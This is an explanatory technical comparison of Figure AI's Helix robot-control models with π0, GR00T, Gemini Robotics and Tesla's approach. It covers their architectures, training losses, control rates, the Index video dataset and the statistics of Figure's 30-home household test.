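# Figure AI's Helix compared with rival robot foundation models

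## Robot foundation models and how Helix works

Helix is the neural network that controls the humanoid robots made by Figure AI, an American company. It takes in images from the robot's cameras and a spoken or written instruction, and outputs movements. Figure released the first version in February 2025, Helix 02 in January 2026 and the current version, Helix 2.5, on 17 September 2026. Helix is a robot foundation model, which is a large neural network trained on varied data and then used, or adapted, for many robot tasks. The older approach was to build a separate controller for each task. According to *Helix*, Figure's account of the first version, that required either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations for every new behaviour.

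Four other developers have comparable projects. Physical Intelligence is a start-up whose π0 models run on robots of several makes. Its *π0.5* (2025) describes the field's biggest challenge as getting even a simple task right in a new setting or with new objects. Google DeepMind builds Gemini Robotics on Google's general-purpose Gemini models. The chipmaker Nvidia develops GR00T, which *GR00T N1.5* (2025) presents as a foundation model for humanoid robots. The carmaker Tesla is developing a humanoid named Optimus and favours an end-to-end approach, in which learned computation handles every step from camera image to movement.

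### From describing a scene to acting in it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a network trained on images and text from the internet. It can describe scenes and follow instructions, but it outputs only text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build VLAs from VLMs because the internet contains a great deal of common sense that no collection of robot recordings does. In Figure's example, a robot running Helix responded to the command "Pick up the desert item" by picking up a toy cactus with the nearer hand.

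Developers use imitation learning to teach a network movements, such as how far to bend a wrist, that it cannot learn from captions and photographs. This means training the network to reproduce recorded demonstrations. The demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the movements the operator commands. The network learns to predict the operator's next movement from the images and joint positions at each moment. For the first Helix, Figure collected about 500 hours of demonstrations from several robots and operators. These recordings had no written instructions, so Figure had a separate VLM look at each clip and write the instruction that would have produced it.

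Copying has a well-known weakness. The network's small errors move the robot into positions that no operator was ever in, where the recordings offer little guidance, so the errors grow. Training on recordings of operators recovering from slips partly fixes this. When Figure trained its robots to sort parcels, as described in *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, it removed slow and failed demonstrations but deliberately kept those in which an operator corrected a slip caused by chance.

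VLMs are also slow, because every new image has to pass through billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on chips small and low-power enough to fit inside the robot. The VLM that Figure chose runs seven to nine times a second on such hardware, which is fast enough to work out which object is the cactus but too slow to close a hand on something that has begun to slip.

A large VLM is slow, but it can still issue fast commands by predicting an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements produced in one go, which the robot can play back at any rate its motors allow. However, the robot cannot react to anything new until the next chunk arrives. Small networks that map camera images straight to movements react quickly but generalise poorly beyond their demonstrations. Figure addressed both problems by running one model of each kind side by side.

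### The original Helix

Figure named the two networks System 2 and System 1, after the distinction in psychology between slow, deliberate thought and fast, automatic thought. System 2 is a VLM with 7 billion parameters. Figure took it from an open-weight release, whose trained parameters anyone could download. System 1 has 80 million parameters, roughly a ninetieth as many. Each network runs on its own graphics chip inside the robot, without waiting for the other.

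A cycle begins when System 2 receives an image from the robot's camera, the positions of its wrists and fingers, and the instruction. System 2 then computes a latent vector, a list of numbers that carries compressed information from one network to another. It writes this vector to memory that both programs can access, then starts again with a newer image.

System 1 reads whichever latent vector is available. It also takes in the camera image and the robot's state through its own vision network, which Figure first trained entirely in simulation. The latent vector joins the features from that network as one more item in System 1's input sequence, so System 1 processes the goal and the view together. It outputs targets for wrist position, the bending and spreading of each finger, and torso and head orientation, but it did not control the legs. These targets cover 35 degrees of freedom, or independent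 directions of movement, and System 1 updates them 200 times a second.

Besides movement commands, the network outputs an estimate of the percentage of the task that is complete. It can therefore predict when to stop, which makes it easier for Figure to combine learned behaviours in sequence.

System 1 outputs 35 values at 200 Hz, or 7,000 numbers a second. Some earlier VLAs represented movements as tokens, the discrete units that language models use for text. Figure argues that this worked for simple robots, such as an arm with a gripper that is either open or shut, but scales badly to a humanoid with ten fingers. System 1 avoids the problem by producing continuous numbers directly.

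Figure trained both networks together with what it calls a standard regression loss, a score of how far the predicted movement lies from the operator's. It does not print the formula. In the commonest version, which squares the error, the arrangement looks like this, with *t* as the present moment and *d* as a short delay:

> latent vector = System 2 (image at time *t − d*, instruction)
>
> predicted movement = System 1 (image at time *t*, latent vector)
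>
> loss = average of (predicted movement − operator's movement)²

System 2 learns which latent vectors to produce from the robot's movement error, because there is no correct vector to compare its output with. Training computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It calculates this gradient backwards from the movement error through System 1, across the latent vector and into System 2. If a slightly different vector would have led System 1 to a better movement, training adjusts System 2's parameters toward producing that vector. The latent vector becomes a code between the two networks that works well for controlling the robot but that people cannot read.

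Training includes the delay *d* because System 2's output always reaches System 1 late on a working robot. If both networks were trained on the same instant, System 1 would learn to rely on current goals, which it never receives in operation. Figure therefore gives System 2 an older image during training and sets *d* to match the difference between the two networks' delays on the real robot.

A regression loss is simple, and a model trained with it runs fast because it produces its answer in one pass. Its weakness, which Figure's account does not discuss, is that it averages different ways of doing the same task. If half the operators reached around a mug from the left and half from the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error would be the path down the middle, into the mug. Consistent demonstrations reduce this danger, which may help explain why Figure reports significant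 gains on the parcel task from working with its operators to make their handling strategies more uniform.

### What happens in an eighth of a second

Take 8 Hz, the middle of System 2's range. A new latent vector arrives every 125 milliseconds. System 1 sends a command every 5 milliseconds, so 25 commands go out under each vector. (At 7 Hz the number is between 28 and 29, at 9 Hz about 22.)

System 1 takes in new images more often than System 2 does, but Figure doesn't disclose enough to tell how many arrive in the 125 milliseconds it takes to send 25 commands. Figure describes System 1 as a 200 Hz loop that takes in the latest observation, which could mean one new image per command. But in its account of parcel sorting, Figure says that System 1 outputs action chunks, which are sequences of commands. Figure makes the robot finish sooner by resampling a chunk to 80 per cent of its length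 and playing it at the usual 200 Hz. For example, a one-second chunk of 200 commands would be cut to 160 and take 0.8 seconds. Figure doesn't give the length of its chunks, the number of commands the robot carries out before System 1 predicts again, or the cameras' frame rate.

An object moving at half a metre per second travels about six centimetres in 125 milliseconds, enough for a hand aimed at its old position to miss. System 1 can redirect the hand towards the new position while the goal, "pick up that bag", stays the same. In Figure's example, two robots running the same weights put away groceries. One is told to hand over a bag of cookies and the other to receive it, while System 1 adjusts to the partner's changing movements.

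The arrangement can fail when the goal goes out of date. If System 2 takes the full 125 milliseconds for a pass, its vector describes a scene that is already 125 milliseconds old when it arrives and nearly 250 milliseconds old when the next vector replaces it. Training with the delay prepares System 1 for ordinary lag, but it helps less if somebody removes the mug or changes the instruction, because System 1 may keep acting on the old goal for up to a quarter of a second.

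A quarter-second delay rarely causes serious harm in a kitchen. A misreading by System 2 could be worse because it can last longer than one cycle. If System 2 mistakes the vase for the mug, its next vector will probably repeat the error, and System 1 has little basis for correcting it because it lacks System 2's training on internet text and images. Figure's account of the first Helix includes no measurements of how often either kind of failure occurs.

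### Helix 02: legs, touch and a third network

Within about a week of Helix's first release, Figure replaced System 1's single-camera view with stereo vision so that it could perceive depth. The new version merges the two cameras' features before they reach the main part of the network, which therefore has no more data to process, so the second camera adds little time. Figure measured 60 per cent higher throughput on parcels than without stereo. It also trained a model to work out the position of the robot's hands from the camera images alone, so that robots with slightly different joints and sensors could calibrate themselves and share one set of weights.

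The larger change was extending Helix's control to the legs. Walking and handling objects interfere with each other: a lifted load shifts the robot's balance, and a step changes what the arms can reach. Conventional robots deal with this by switching between separate controllers, so they walk, stop, steady themselves, reach and grasp before walking again. In the design described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 1 now produces target positions for every joint from the legs to the fingers, still at 200 Hz, and a new network, System 0, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. System 0 therefore adjusts for balance and contact five times for each set of targets.

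System 0 is a small network, with 10 million parameters, that takes in the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base but no camera images. Figure converted over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement to the robot's joints, then trained the network to reproduce it in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. It ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied their properties at random so that the controller would not depend on the details of any one. The single goal of following human motion covers walking, crouching and other movements, whereas the usual alternative is to design a separate score for each. Figure reports that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

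System 1 also receives input from new cameras and touch sensors. Cameras in the palms show objects that the hand hides from the head cameras, such as a single pill being picked out of an organiser. Fingertip sensors register forces as small as three grams, which lets the network regulate its grip. System 2 keeps its old role with a wider range of instructions, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it, while the networks below it control the footsteps. Figure does not give the new sizes of System 1 and System 2, or System 2's rate.

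Helix 02 consists of three networks that take different inputs and run at different speeds, one of which was trained in simulation without any images. Figure calls the whole "a single neural system", which is misleading as a description of the architecture. The phrase is fair in a loose sense, because learned networks operate at every level and the robot, unlike conventional designs, doesn't need a hand-written program to switch it from walking to grasping. Figure also writes that a single unified network connects every sensor "directly to every actuator", but by its own account System 1 issues targets and System 0 drives the motors.

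In 2025, Figure had used "single" to mean that one set of weights, covering both System 2 and System 1, handled every task without further training on any of them. That was a different and stronger claim, about versatility.

### What is known about Helix 2.5

Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, announced Helix 2.5 in a thread on X. The company's write-up is titled "Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization", and the preview in Adcock (2026) describes the model as "the most advanced neural network Figure has built". "Zero-shot" here means that the homes and objects were new to the model, though the three household tasks were not. Figure also used the word "network" for Helix 02, so the singular doesn't establish how Helix 2.5 is designed.

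Three accounts discuss the write-up in some detail: a Korean post by 박정환 (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, and two Chinese articles, 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) and 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. All three report that Helix 02 started from a ready-made VLM, whereas Helix 2.5 started from random weights and was pretrained (given its first, broad round of training) only on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour. None mentions Systems 0, 1 or 2.

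| | Helix (February 2025) | Helix 02 (January 2026) | Helix 2.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ready-made VLM for System 2 | Ready-made VLM | Random weights |
| System 2 | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 Hz | Size and rate not given | Not reported |
| System 1 | 80 million parameters, 200 Hz | Size not given, 200 Hz | Not reported |
| System 0 | None | 10 million parameters, 1,000 Hz | Not reported |
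| Body parts controlled | Upper body | Whole body | Whole body |
| Separate training per task | None | Not stated | Yes, for each of the three tested tasks |

It is therefore unclear whether Figure has kept the three-system split. System 0 could have carried over unchanged, since it never depended on a VLM. What happened to System 2 is harder to guess. In earlier versions it supplied what a VLM had already learned from the internet, and a model trained from random weights on Index alone has no such knowledge. Figure may still run a slow network and a fast one, both now trained on human behaviour, or it may have merged them.

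The accounts also don't explain where Helix 2.5 gets its grasp of language, or whether it needed much for this test. As 박정환 points out, Figure trained a separate version of the shared base model for each of the three tasks, rather than using one model for all of them, and kept each version fixed across all the homes. A robot running the towel-folding version doesn't need to be told to fold towels. The first Helix could fetch "the desert item" because its VLM already connected deserts with cacti, but no report establishes that Helix 2.5 could do the same. The timing worked out above also applies only to the 2025 design, because no one has reported a control rate for the current model.

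## How the rival models turn images into movement

Physical Intelligence and Nvidia have published the sizes, training losses and timings of their models, so outsiders know more about those designs than about Helix 2.5. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the current generation to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google had trained a VLM to output robot actions directly, writing each movement as a string of tokens. Physical Intelligence's π0 and Nvidia's GR00T also use a VLM, but they produce movement with a faster method than writing tokens.

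### π0 and flow matching

Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, takes in two or three camera images, a language command and the angles of the robot's joints. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) started with PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, and added 300 million more, which they call the action expert. Helix ran its two networks as separate programs, but π0 is a single transformer (the type of network behind language models) with two sets of weights. Images and words go through the VLM's weights, while joint angles and movements go through the action expert's. The two sets interact only in the attention layers, where each item in the sequence can use information from others. The action expert can therefore use the VLM's processing of the whole scene, whereas Helix's System 1 received one latent vector.

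The action expert produces a chunk of 50 movements by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method used in image generators. In training, a program mixes a recorded chunk with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise towards the recording:

> A<sup>τ</sup> = τA + (1 − τ)ε
>
> loss = average of ‖v(A<sup>τ</sup>, o) − (A − ε)‖²

- *A* is the recorded chunk of 50 movements.
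- *ε* is a chunk of the same size filled with random numbers from a normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- *τ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of the recording in the mixture. At 0 the mixture is pure noise and at 1 it is the recording.
- *A<sup>τ</sup>* is the mixture itself (the raised τ is a label, not a power).
- *o* is the observation, meaning the images, the command and the joint angles.
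- *v* is the network's output, a direction with as many numbers as the chunk.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences, and the average runs over recordings, noise and values of τ.

Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their procedure for running the model only works with A − ε, so the printed sign looks like a mistake. They also draw low values of τ more often, because they expect getting from the images to a roughly correct movement to be harder than refining that movement.

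To act, the robot's computer fills a chunk with pure noise and then repeatedly nudges it in the direction the network gives:

> A<sup>τ+δ</sup> = A<sup>τ</sup> + δ · v(A<sup>τ</sup>, o), with δ = 0.1

Ten such steps raise τ from 0 to 1 and turn the noise into a usable movement. With three cameras and an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, the image encoders take 14 milliseconds, the pass over the observation takes 32, and all ten steps take 27, for a total of 73 milliseconds. The ten steps take little time because only the small action expert repeats its work, while the VLM's results stay in memory. For the mobile robot, Black and colleagues ran the model on a separate machine over Wi-Fi, which added about 13 milliseconds.

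Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, but the model predicts again only after 25 of them, so the robots act on new images every half second. Two types of arm that run at 20 commands a second do so every 0.8 seconds. A command rate, including Helix's 200 Hz, is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a robot reacts.

### When two movements are equally good

When half the demonstrations pass a mug on the left and half on the right, training a model to minimise squared error favours the average of the two paths, which runs into the mug. If the left-hand path is −1 and the right-hand path is +1, an output of 0 has an average squared error of 1, compared with 2 for either path.

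The flow-matching loss is also a squared error, so it averages too, but only over the directions possible from a particular mixture, and the mixture's value helps indicate which side it came from. If the mixture is at 0.5 halfway through, at τ = 0.5, it could have come from +1 with noise of 0, or from −1 with noise of 2. Under a normal distribution, noise near 0 is about seven times as likely as noise near 2, so the right-hand path has a probability of about 88%, and the weighted average direction is about +0.52. The next step therefore moves the chunk further right, which makes the right-hand path likelier still. A chunk that begins on the other side of zero ends up going left. The initial noise determines which side the robot takes, and it avoids the mug in both cases.

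This idealised case assumes a perfectly trained network and images that favour neither side. When demonstrations are consistent, or the images make the right movement clear, regression loses little and avoids flow matching's repeated steps. Flow matching also starts every chunk from fresh noise, so two successive chunks may not agree. Black and colleagues tried averaging overlapping chunks and found that the robots did worse. They do not explain why, but averaging a leftward plan with a rightward one would bring back the problem with regression.

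### π0.5: a written subtask first

π0.5 followed in April 2025. Given "put away the dishes", it first generates a short written subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then a chunk of movements for that subtask. In the notation of Physical Intelligence, with some symbols put into words:

> p(movements, subtask | observation, task) = p(subtask | observation, task) × p(movements | observation, subtask)

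The last term leaves out the overall task. Once the model has chosen the subtask "pick up the plate", its movements depend only on those words, the camera images and the joint readings. One set of weights handles both stages, though the model chooses subtasks less often than movements. This is a slow-fast split inside a single model, in which the slow stage passes the fast stage a sentence that people can read, whereas Helix passes a latent vector. A sentence can also carry less detail than a vector, which became a concern with the next version.

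Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 in two stages because tokens and flow matching have opposite strengths. A VLA learns much faster from movements compressed into tokens, but it is slow at run time because it has to generate the tokens one after another. The first stage, of 280,000 training steps, therefore used tokens alone. The second added the action expert, starting from random weights, for 80,000 more:

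> loss = token error + α × flow-matching loss, with α = 10

The token error is cross-entropy, the usual measure for language models, which is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct next token. The finished model uses tokens for the subtask and flow matching for the movements. It outputs 18 or 19 target values at 50 Hz to control two arms, their grippers, a torso lift and a wheeled base. Simple controllers follow those targets, with no separate trajectory planner or collision check. Because the robots had wheels, they did not need anything like Helix's System 0 to keep their balance.

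### π0.7: steering by pictures and labels

π0.7, of April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, combined a 4-billion-parameter VLM from Google's Gemma 3 family with an action expert of 860 million. It accepts up to four camera views, each with up to six frames of history a second apart, so it can take account of something that has since left the picture. The authors present the work as a way to use more varied data and disclaim any aim of proposing a new architecture. The main novelty is in the prompt.

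A subtask such as "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle, so π0.7 can also take subgoal images, which show how the scene should look from the robot's cameras a few seconds later. A separate 14-billion-parameter image generator produces them from the current view and the subtask. The prompt can also contain what Ai and colleagues call episode metadata: the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a label for whether the robot made a mistake. During training, this metadata describes what happened, including in poor attempts. At run time, the operators always ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed faster than most recordings of the task.

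Flow matching avoids averaging a clumsy way of folding a shirt with a skilled one, but it reproduces each about as often as it occurs in the data. The labels let the operator ask for the skilled one. Classifier-free guidance can strengthen that request. The model computes one direction with the labels and another without them, then pushes further along the difference between the two.

π0.7 also differs from the first Helix in how its halves learn. In Helix, the error in the movement adjusted System 2 as well as System 1. Ai and colleagues block that path. The VLM learns by predicting tokenised movements, and the action expert reads the VLM's internal values without changing them, because they consider the token loss more stable.

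The full system runs at several speeds:

- The image generator needs 1.25 seconds for a set of subgoals on four H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors. It makes a new set when the subtask changes or after four seconds.
- A second model, with the same basic design as π0.7, chooses the subtasks (a person can do this instead, by speaking).
- π0.7 itself takes 38 milliseconds per chunk on one H100 in its smallest configuration, and up to 127 with history and subgoal images.
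- The robot plays 15 or 25 commands of each 50-command chunk, at 50 Hz on most of the machines, so a new chunk takes over every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

None of these models waits for the others. π0.7 uses the latest available subtask and subgoal, much as System 1 uses the latest latent vector. The developers also simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training, and the model accounts for the commands left from the old chunk so that the new chunk follows smoothly.

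Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that runs the company's latest models in the cloud and sends movements back to customers' robots over the network. Most of the early users' robots shown in the announcement worked this way, although some had connection problems. At the end of October 2026, the company's research list included no model newer than π0.7.

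### GR00T: from two systems to a predicted future

Nvidia released GR00T N1 in March 2025, a month after the first Helix. Like Helix, it has a System 2 and a System 1, a distinction that *GR00T N1* (2025) credits to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 2 is a VLM that runs at 10 Hz and has 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion parameters. System 1 is a diffusion transformer trained with the same flow-matching loss as π0. It refines noise into 16 movements at a time, in four steps compared with π0's ten.

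System 1 reads a whole sequence of features from System 2, one for each piece of the image and text. Nvidia's researchers found that features from a middle layer of the VLM worked better than those from the last layer and were faster to compute. They also gave each type of robot its own small input and output networks, so that the same core model could control a single arm or a humanoid with two hands. Helix had no such networks because Figure built it for its own robots.

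Nvidia says System 1 runs at 120 Hz. A chunk of 16 movements takes 63.9 milliseconds to compute on an L40, a data-centre graphics card, so System 1 can produce fewer than 16 new chunks a second on that card. The 120 Hz figure must therefore be the rate of individual movement commands rather than new chunks. At that rate, a chunk lasts 133 milliseconds, about the time between two updates of Helix's System 2.

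The current version, GR00T 2, divides the work differently. Nvidia introduced it on 9 November 2026 at a robotics conference in Austin, and *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) lists "world action models" among the company's new technologies. In such a model, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), one diffusion transformer predicts the robot's movements and the coming camera frames together. When a robot pushes a part into a slot, the model has to predict both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. The model can therefore train on ordinary video of people, because the video shows the consequences of actions even though it contains no motor commands.

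A separate reasoning model plans the steps and checks the results, while GR00T 2 carries out the steps and recovers from slips. N1 combined slow reasoning and fast control in one jointly trained model, but they are now split between two models. A faster variant of GR00T 2, called Turbo, takes about 124 milliseconds per movement prediction. 易 also reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, took 18.56 seconds for a single inference in a robot test, about 150 times as long. A general reasoning model with that delay can choose the next step but is too slow to catch a slipping part.

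### Gemini Robotics: a planner and an actor

Google DeepMind uses separate models for planning and movement. Gemini Robotics-ER does the planning. ER stands for embodied reasoning, which *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines as a VLM's ability to relate objects and spatial concepts to the real world and use them for robotics. A model with this ability can control a robot to a limited extent without training on movement data, for example by writing code that calls the robot's existing movement functions. Gemini Robotics, the VLA, produces movements itself.

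The first version of Google's Gemini Robotics, released in March 2025, split its vision-language-action (VLA) model between Google's data centres and the robot. A large backbone in the data centres processed the images and the instruction in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot turned the result into movements. It took about 250 milliseconds to go from a camera image to a chunk, or short sequence, of actions, and the chunks supplied 50 commands a second. The original Helix didn't use a network connection for this process, so a dropped connection couldn't interrupt it, but its vision-language model had to be small enough to run on the robot. In June 2025 Google added a version of its VLA model that runs entirely on the robot.

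*Gemini Robotics 1.5*, from autumn 2025, gave the planner a larger role. The ER model breaks a long task into steps, can look up information such as local recycling rules on the web, and passes each step to the VLA in ordinary language. The VLA can also write out a short chain of reasoning before it moves. People can read both the instructions and the reasoning, as they can π0.5's subtasks. Later releases may divide the work differently.

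### Tesla: one network for cars, and perhaps for robots

Tesla's engineers have said far more about cars than about Optimus. In a conference talk in October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described the driving system as a single network. It takes in video from seven cameras, along with the route and the car's own motion and sound, and outputs steering and acceleration. Training uses the error in those controls to adjust the whole network, including the part that processes pixels. Elluswamy argued that separate modules for seeing and planning would lose information where they meet, and that programmers cannot write rules for every judgement, such as whether to drive through a puddle or swerve briefly into an empty oncoming lane.

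Elluswamy said much less about Optimus, claiming only that the same approach carries over to the humanoid. That could mean shared weights, a shared architecture or only a shared training method. The difference matters because a car needs two outputs, while a humanoid needs dozens. The first Helix had 35 for the upper body alone. Elluswamy gave no parameter count or control rate for the robot and did not explain how it produces movements. The term "end-to-end" does not identify the design either, since it also fits Helix, in which Figure trained System 2 and System 1 together from the movement error.

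### The five designs compared

In the table, "not given" means that the accounts discussed here contain no figure or description.

| Model | What decides | How it produces movement | Rate | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 (September 2026) | Not given; System 2 and System 1 in 2025 | Not given; regression in 2025 | Not given; 200 Hz in 2025 | Not given; on the robot in 2025 |
| π0.7 (April 2026) | VLM with action expert; separate models for subtasks and subgoal images | Flow matching, 5 steps, chunks of 50 | Up to 50 Hz; new chunk every 0.3–0.5 s on 50 Hz robots | H100 processors |
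| GR00T 2 (November 2026) | Diffusion transformer under a reasoning model | Diffusion, together with future frames | About 124 ms per prediction (Turbo) | Not given |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) | ER model plans, VLA acts | Action chunks; method not given | 50 Hz in first version | Cloud and robot in first version |
| Tesla Optimus | One network, if the car design carries over | Not given | Not given | Not given |

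None of the developers' papers discussed here trains two of these five designs on the same recordings and compares them on the same robot. The rates can't be used to rank the designs either, because they come from different processors, and some count commands while others count predictions.

The papers contain fair tests of single components. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 with and without episode metadata, and the version without it did worse on laundry, espresso-making and box-building, especially in tasks completed per hour. This is good evidence for labelling mixed data. Black and colleagues found that separate weights for movements worked better than shared ones. They also trained OpenVLA, an older model that outputs movements as tokens, on π0's data, and π0 did much better on the same robots. But OpenVLA predicted one movement at a time, so the result does not separate the benefit of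 flow matching from that of predicting movements in chunks. Their comparison of π0 with a version built without a VLM does not isolate the VLM's benefit either, because that version was also smaller, with only 470 million parameters.

The closest test of Helix's method, regression, against diffusion comes from research outside the five companies' product lines. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kim, Finn and Liang adapted one VLA with each method, using the same simulated robot and demonstrations. Regression, trained to minimize absolute error, did about as well as diffusion and ran faster. Minimizing absolute error does not solve the mug problem, so the demonstrations probably contained few such cases. This evidence suggests that the advantage of flow matching depends on how varied the demonstrations are, and that regression was a reasonable choice for Figure's first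 Helix, given recordings the company could keep consistent.

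## Training data and what it has been shown to do

Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation. These recordings suited imitation learning well, but teleoperation data is slow to collect because each hour takes up a robot and an operator, and recording in a new room means moving the equipment. Figure has since turned to recordings of people doing ordinary work, which need no robot. But a video of someone folding a towel contains no motor commands, and human hands differ from the robot's.

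### From teleoperation to Index

The change began later in 2025 with video filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes, and described filming people going about their day in some of them. Figure trained Helix on this video alone to walk to a place named in a command, such as the fridge. The transfer to the robot was zero-shot, because the training video showed only people doing the task. The network output velocity commands for moving forwards or sideways and for turning.

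Walking is an easy case for this kind of transfer because a camera worn by someone walking round a table records most of what a robot needs to take the same route. Video of a hand closing on a cup does not record the forces involved or show how a robot should divide the grip among its own fingers. Figure did not give a success rate for the walking.

Index opened data collection to anyone with a phone. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company first tried to buy data, but no vendor could supply the quantity, variety and quality that Helix needed. It then built an app that people use to film themselves doing chores or paid work. After four months, the app had 264,000 downloads in 108 countries. Its users had uploaded over 16 million videos and earned $15 million, an average of just under a dollar per video.

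Uploads have grown quickly from 30 minutes of video per second at the public launch. In October, the rate was 35 minutes per second, from more than 90,000 weekly contributors (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). A month later, it was 81 minutes per second, from 210,000 weekly uploaders (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*). That is about 117,000 hours a day, over 200 times the length of the first Helix's entire set of demonstrations.

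Software rejects uploaded videos with poor picture quality or the wrong content, and analysts check samples from each user for attempts to cheat the filters. Another program converts each segment into a list of numbers that represents its content, then discards segments too similar to ones already accepted. Figure also balances the mix of tasks and adds written captions at several levels of detail. Index contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 places per 1,000 hours collected. Figure does not say what share of the uploads it keeps.

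Helix 2.5 may get its grasp of language from the captions. However, none of these steps turns a video into movements a robot could copy, and Figure does not explain how it does that in its account of Index.

### The test in 30 homes

Helix 02 had learned its tasks from data collected where the robot would work. To test whether Helix 2.5 needed such data, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, collected no data in them, and had its robots tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each of these three tasks on data from other places, so only the homes and objects were new. The company set aside the test toys, towels and bedding beforehand, then used an AI model and a human reviewer to check that none appeared in the task data.

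Each task had 140 trials. Staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, put down the towels without controlling their creases, and disarranged the bedding. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* gives the counts:

| Task | Needed for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | Both pillows and both sides of the duvet in place at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
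| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

There was no partial credit. A trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety or if the robot exceeded the time limit. The limits were one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. Figure gives the rate without Index as 9% in its text, but its counts come to 8.3%.

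All-or-nothing scoring lowers success rates on tasks with many parts, because one unrepaired mistake fails the whole task. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate would imply about 94% per toy (0.94^14 ≈ 0.4). The same calculation for towels gives about 89% each. The robot therefore handled most individual objects correctly, but rarely went long without a mistake it could not repair.

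爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the trials as blind, which normally means that the people scoring them did not know which model was running. It also reports that no test task made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used for pretraining. Figure therefore did not build the dataset around the test, but 1.90% of a dataset this large can still be many hours. Uploads arrive at 30 minutes of data per second, or 43,200 hours a day before filtering, and 1.90% of that is about 820 hours, more than all the demonstrations used to train the first Helix.

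### Sampling error and the choice of baseline

Another 420 trials would not give exactly 56% again. If the trials were independent, the usual 95% margin would be:

> 1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420) ≈ 0.047

The margin is about 5 percentage points either way, or a range from 52% to 61%. But trials in the same home share a floor, a bed frame and the same lighting, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of trials per home, here 14 on average, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. *ρ* cannot be calculated from Figure's published totals. A value of 0.1 would widen the margin to about 7 points, and 0.2 to about 9. 极客公园 reports at least one success in every home, so the failures were not all concentrated in a few difficult homes.

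The 48-point gap between 8% and 56% is larger than the margin of error under any such correction. Even if all the trials in a home had the same outcome, that margin would be about 20 points.

The gap is between a model pretrained on Index and one with no pretraining. Both had the same architecture, settings and task data, but the second started from random weights, as 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) explains. It had to learn both to recognise a towel and to fold it from the task recordings alone. Developers seldom build robot models this way. Helix 02 and π0.7, for example, both started from a VLM. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining. Showing that it is also better than starting from a VLM would take a third model, started from a VLM and trained on the same task data.

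Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 model trained for the same job. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and had a similar success rate, even though it was tested in the 30 new homes and Helix 02 was tested in a place where some of its training data had been recorded. This is encouraging for Index, but the models also differed in starting point, task data and test sites, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

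### The scaling result

Figure also claims that adding Index data improves the model by a predictable amount. It trained four models of the same size on datasets with 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the smallest amount of data, each containing the one before. It then gave all four the same further training on the task data and measured their error in predicting the movements in recordings it had held back. The error fell with every doubling. Before training the model on the largest dataset, Figure forecast its error from the results of the other three. The forecast missed by 0.54% of the total change in error between the smallest and largest datasets.

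The forecast was accurate, but it is only one forecast. A common curve for such results, loss = a + b × (amount of data)<sup>−c</sup>, has three adjustable numbers, so three results can be enough to fit it exactly, and a fourth is needed to test it. Press accounts of the experiment do not include the formula Figure used.

The larger limitation is that the curve measures action-prediction loss, not task success. Held-out recordings do not capture how small errors build up over a long job such as making a bed. Lower loss probably leads to more finished beds, but this experiment cannot show how many more. Figure published success rates with and without Index, but not for the four dataset sizes. 腾讯科技 adds that the model's size stayed fixed, so the result does not show that larger models would do better.

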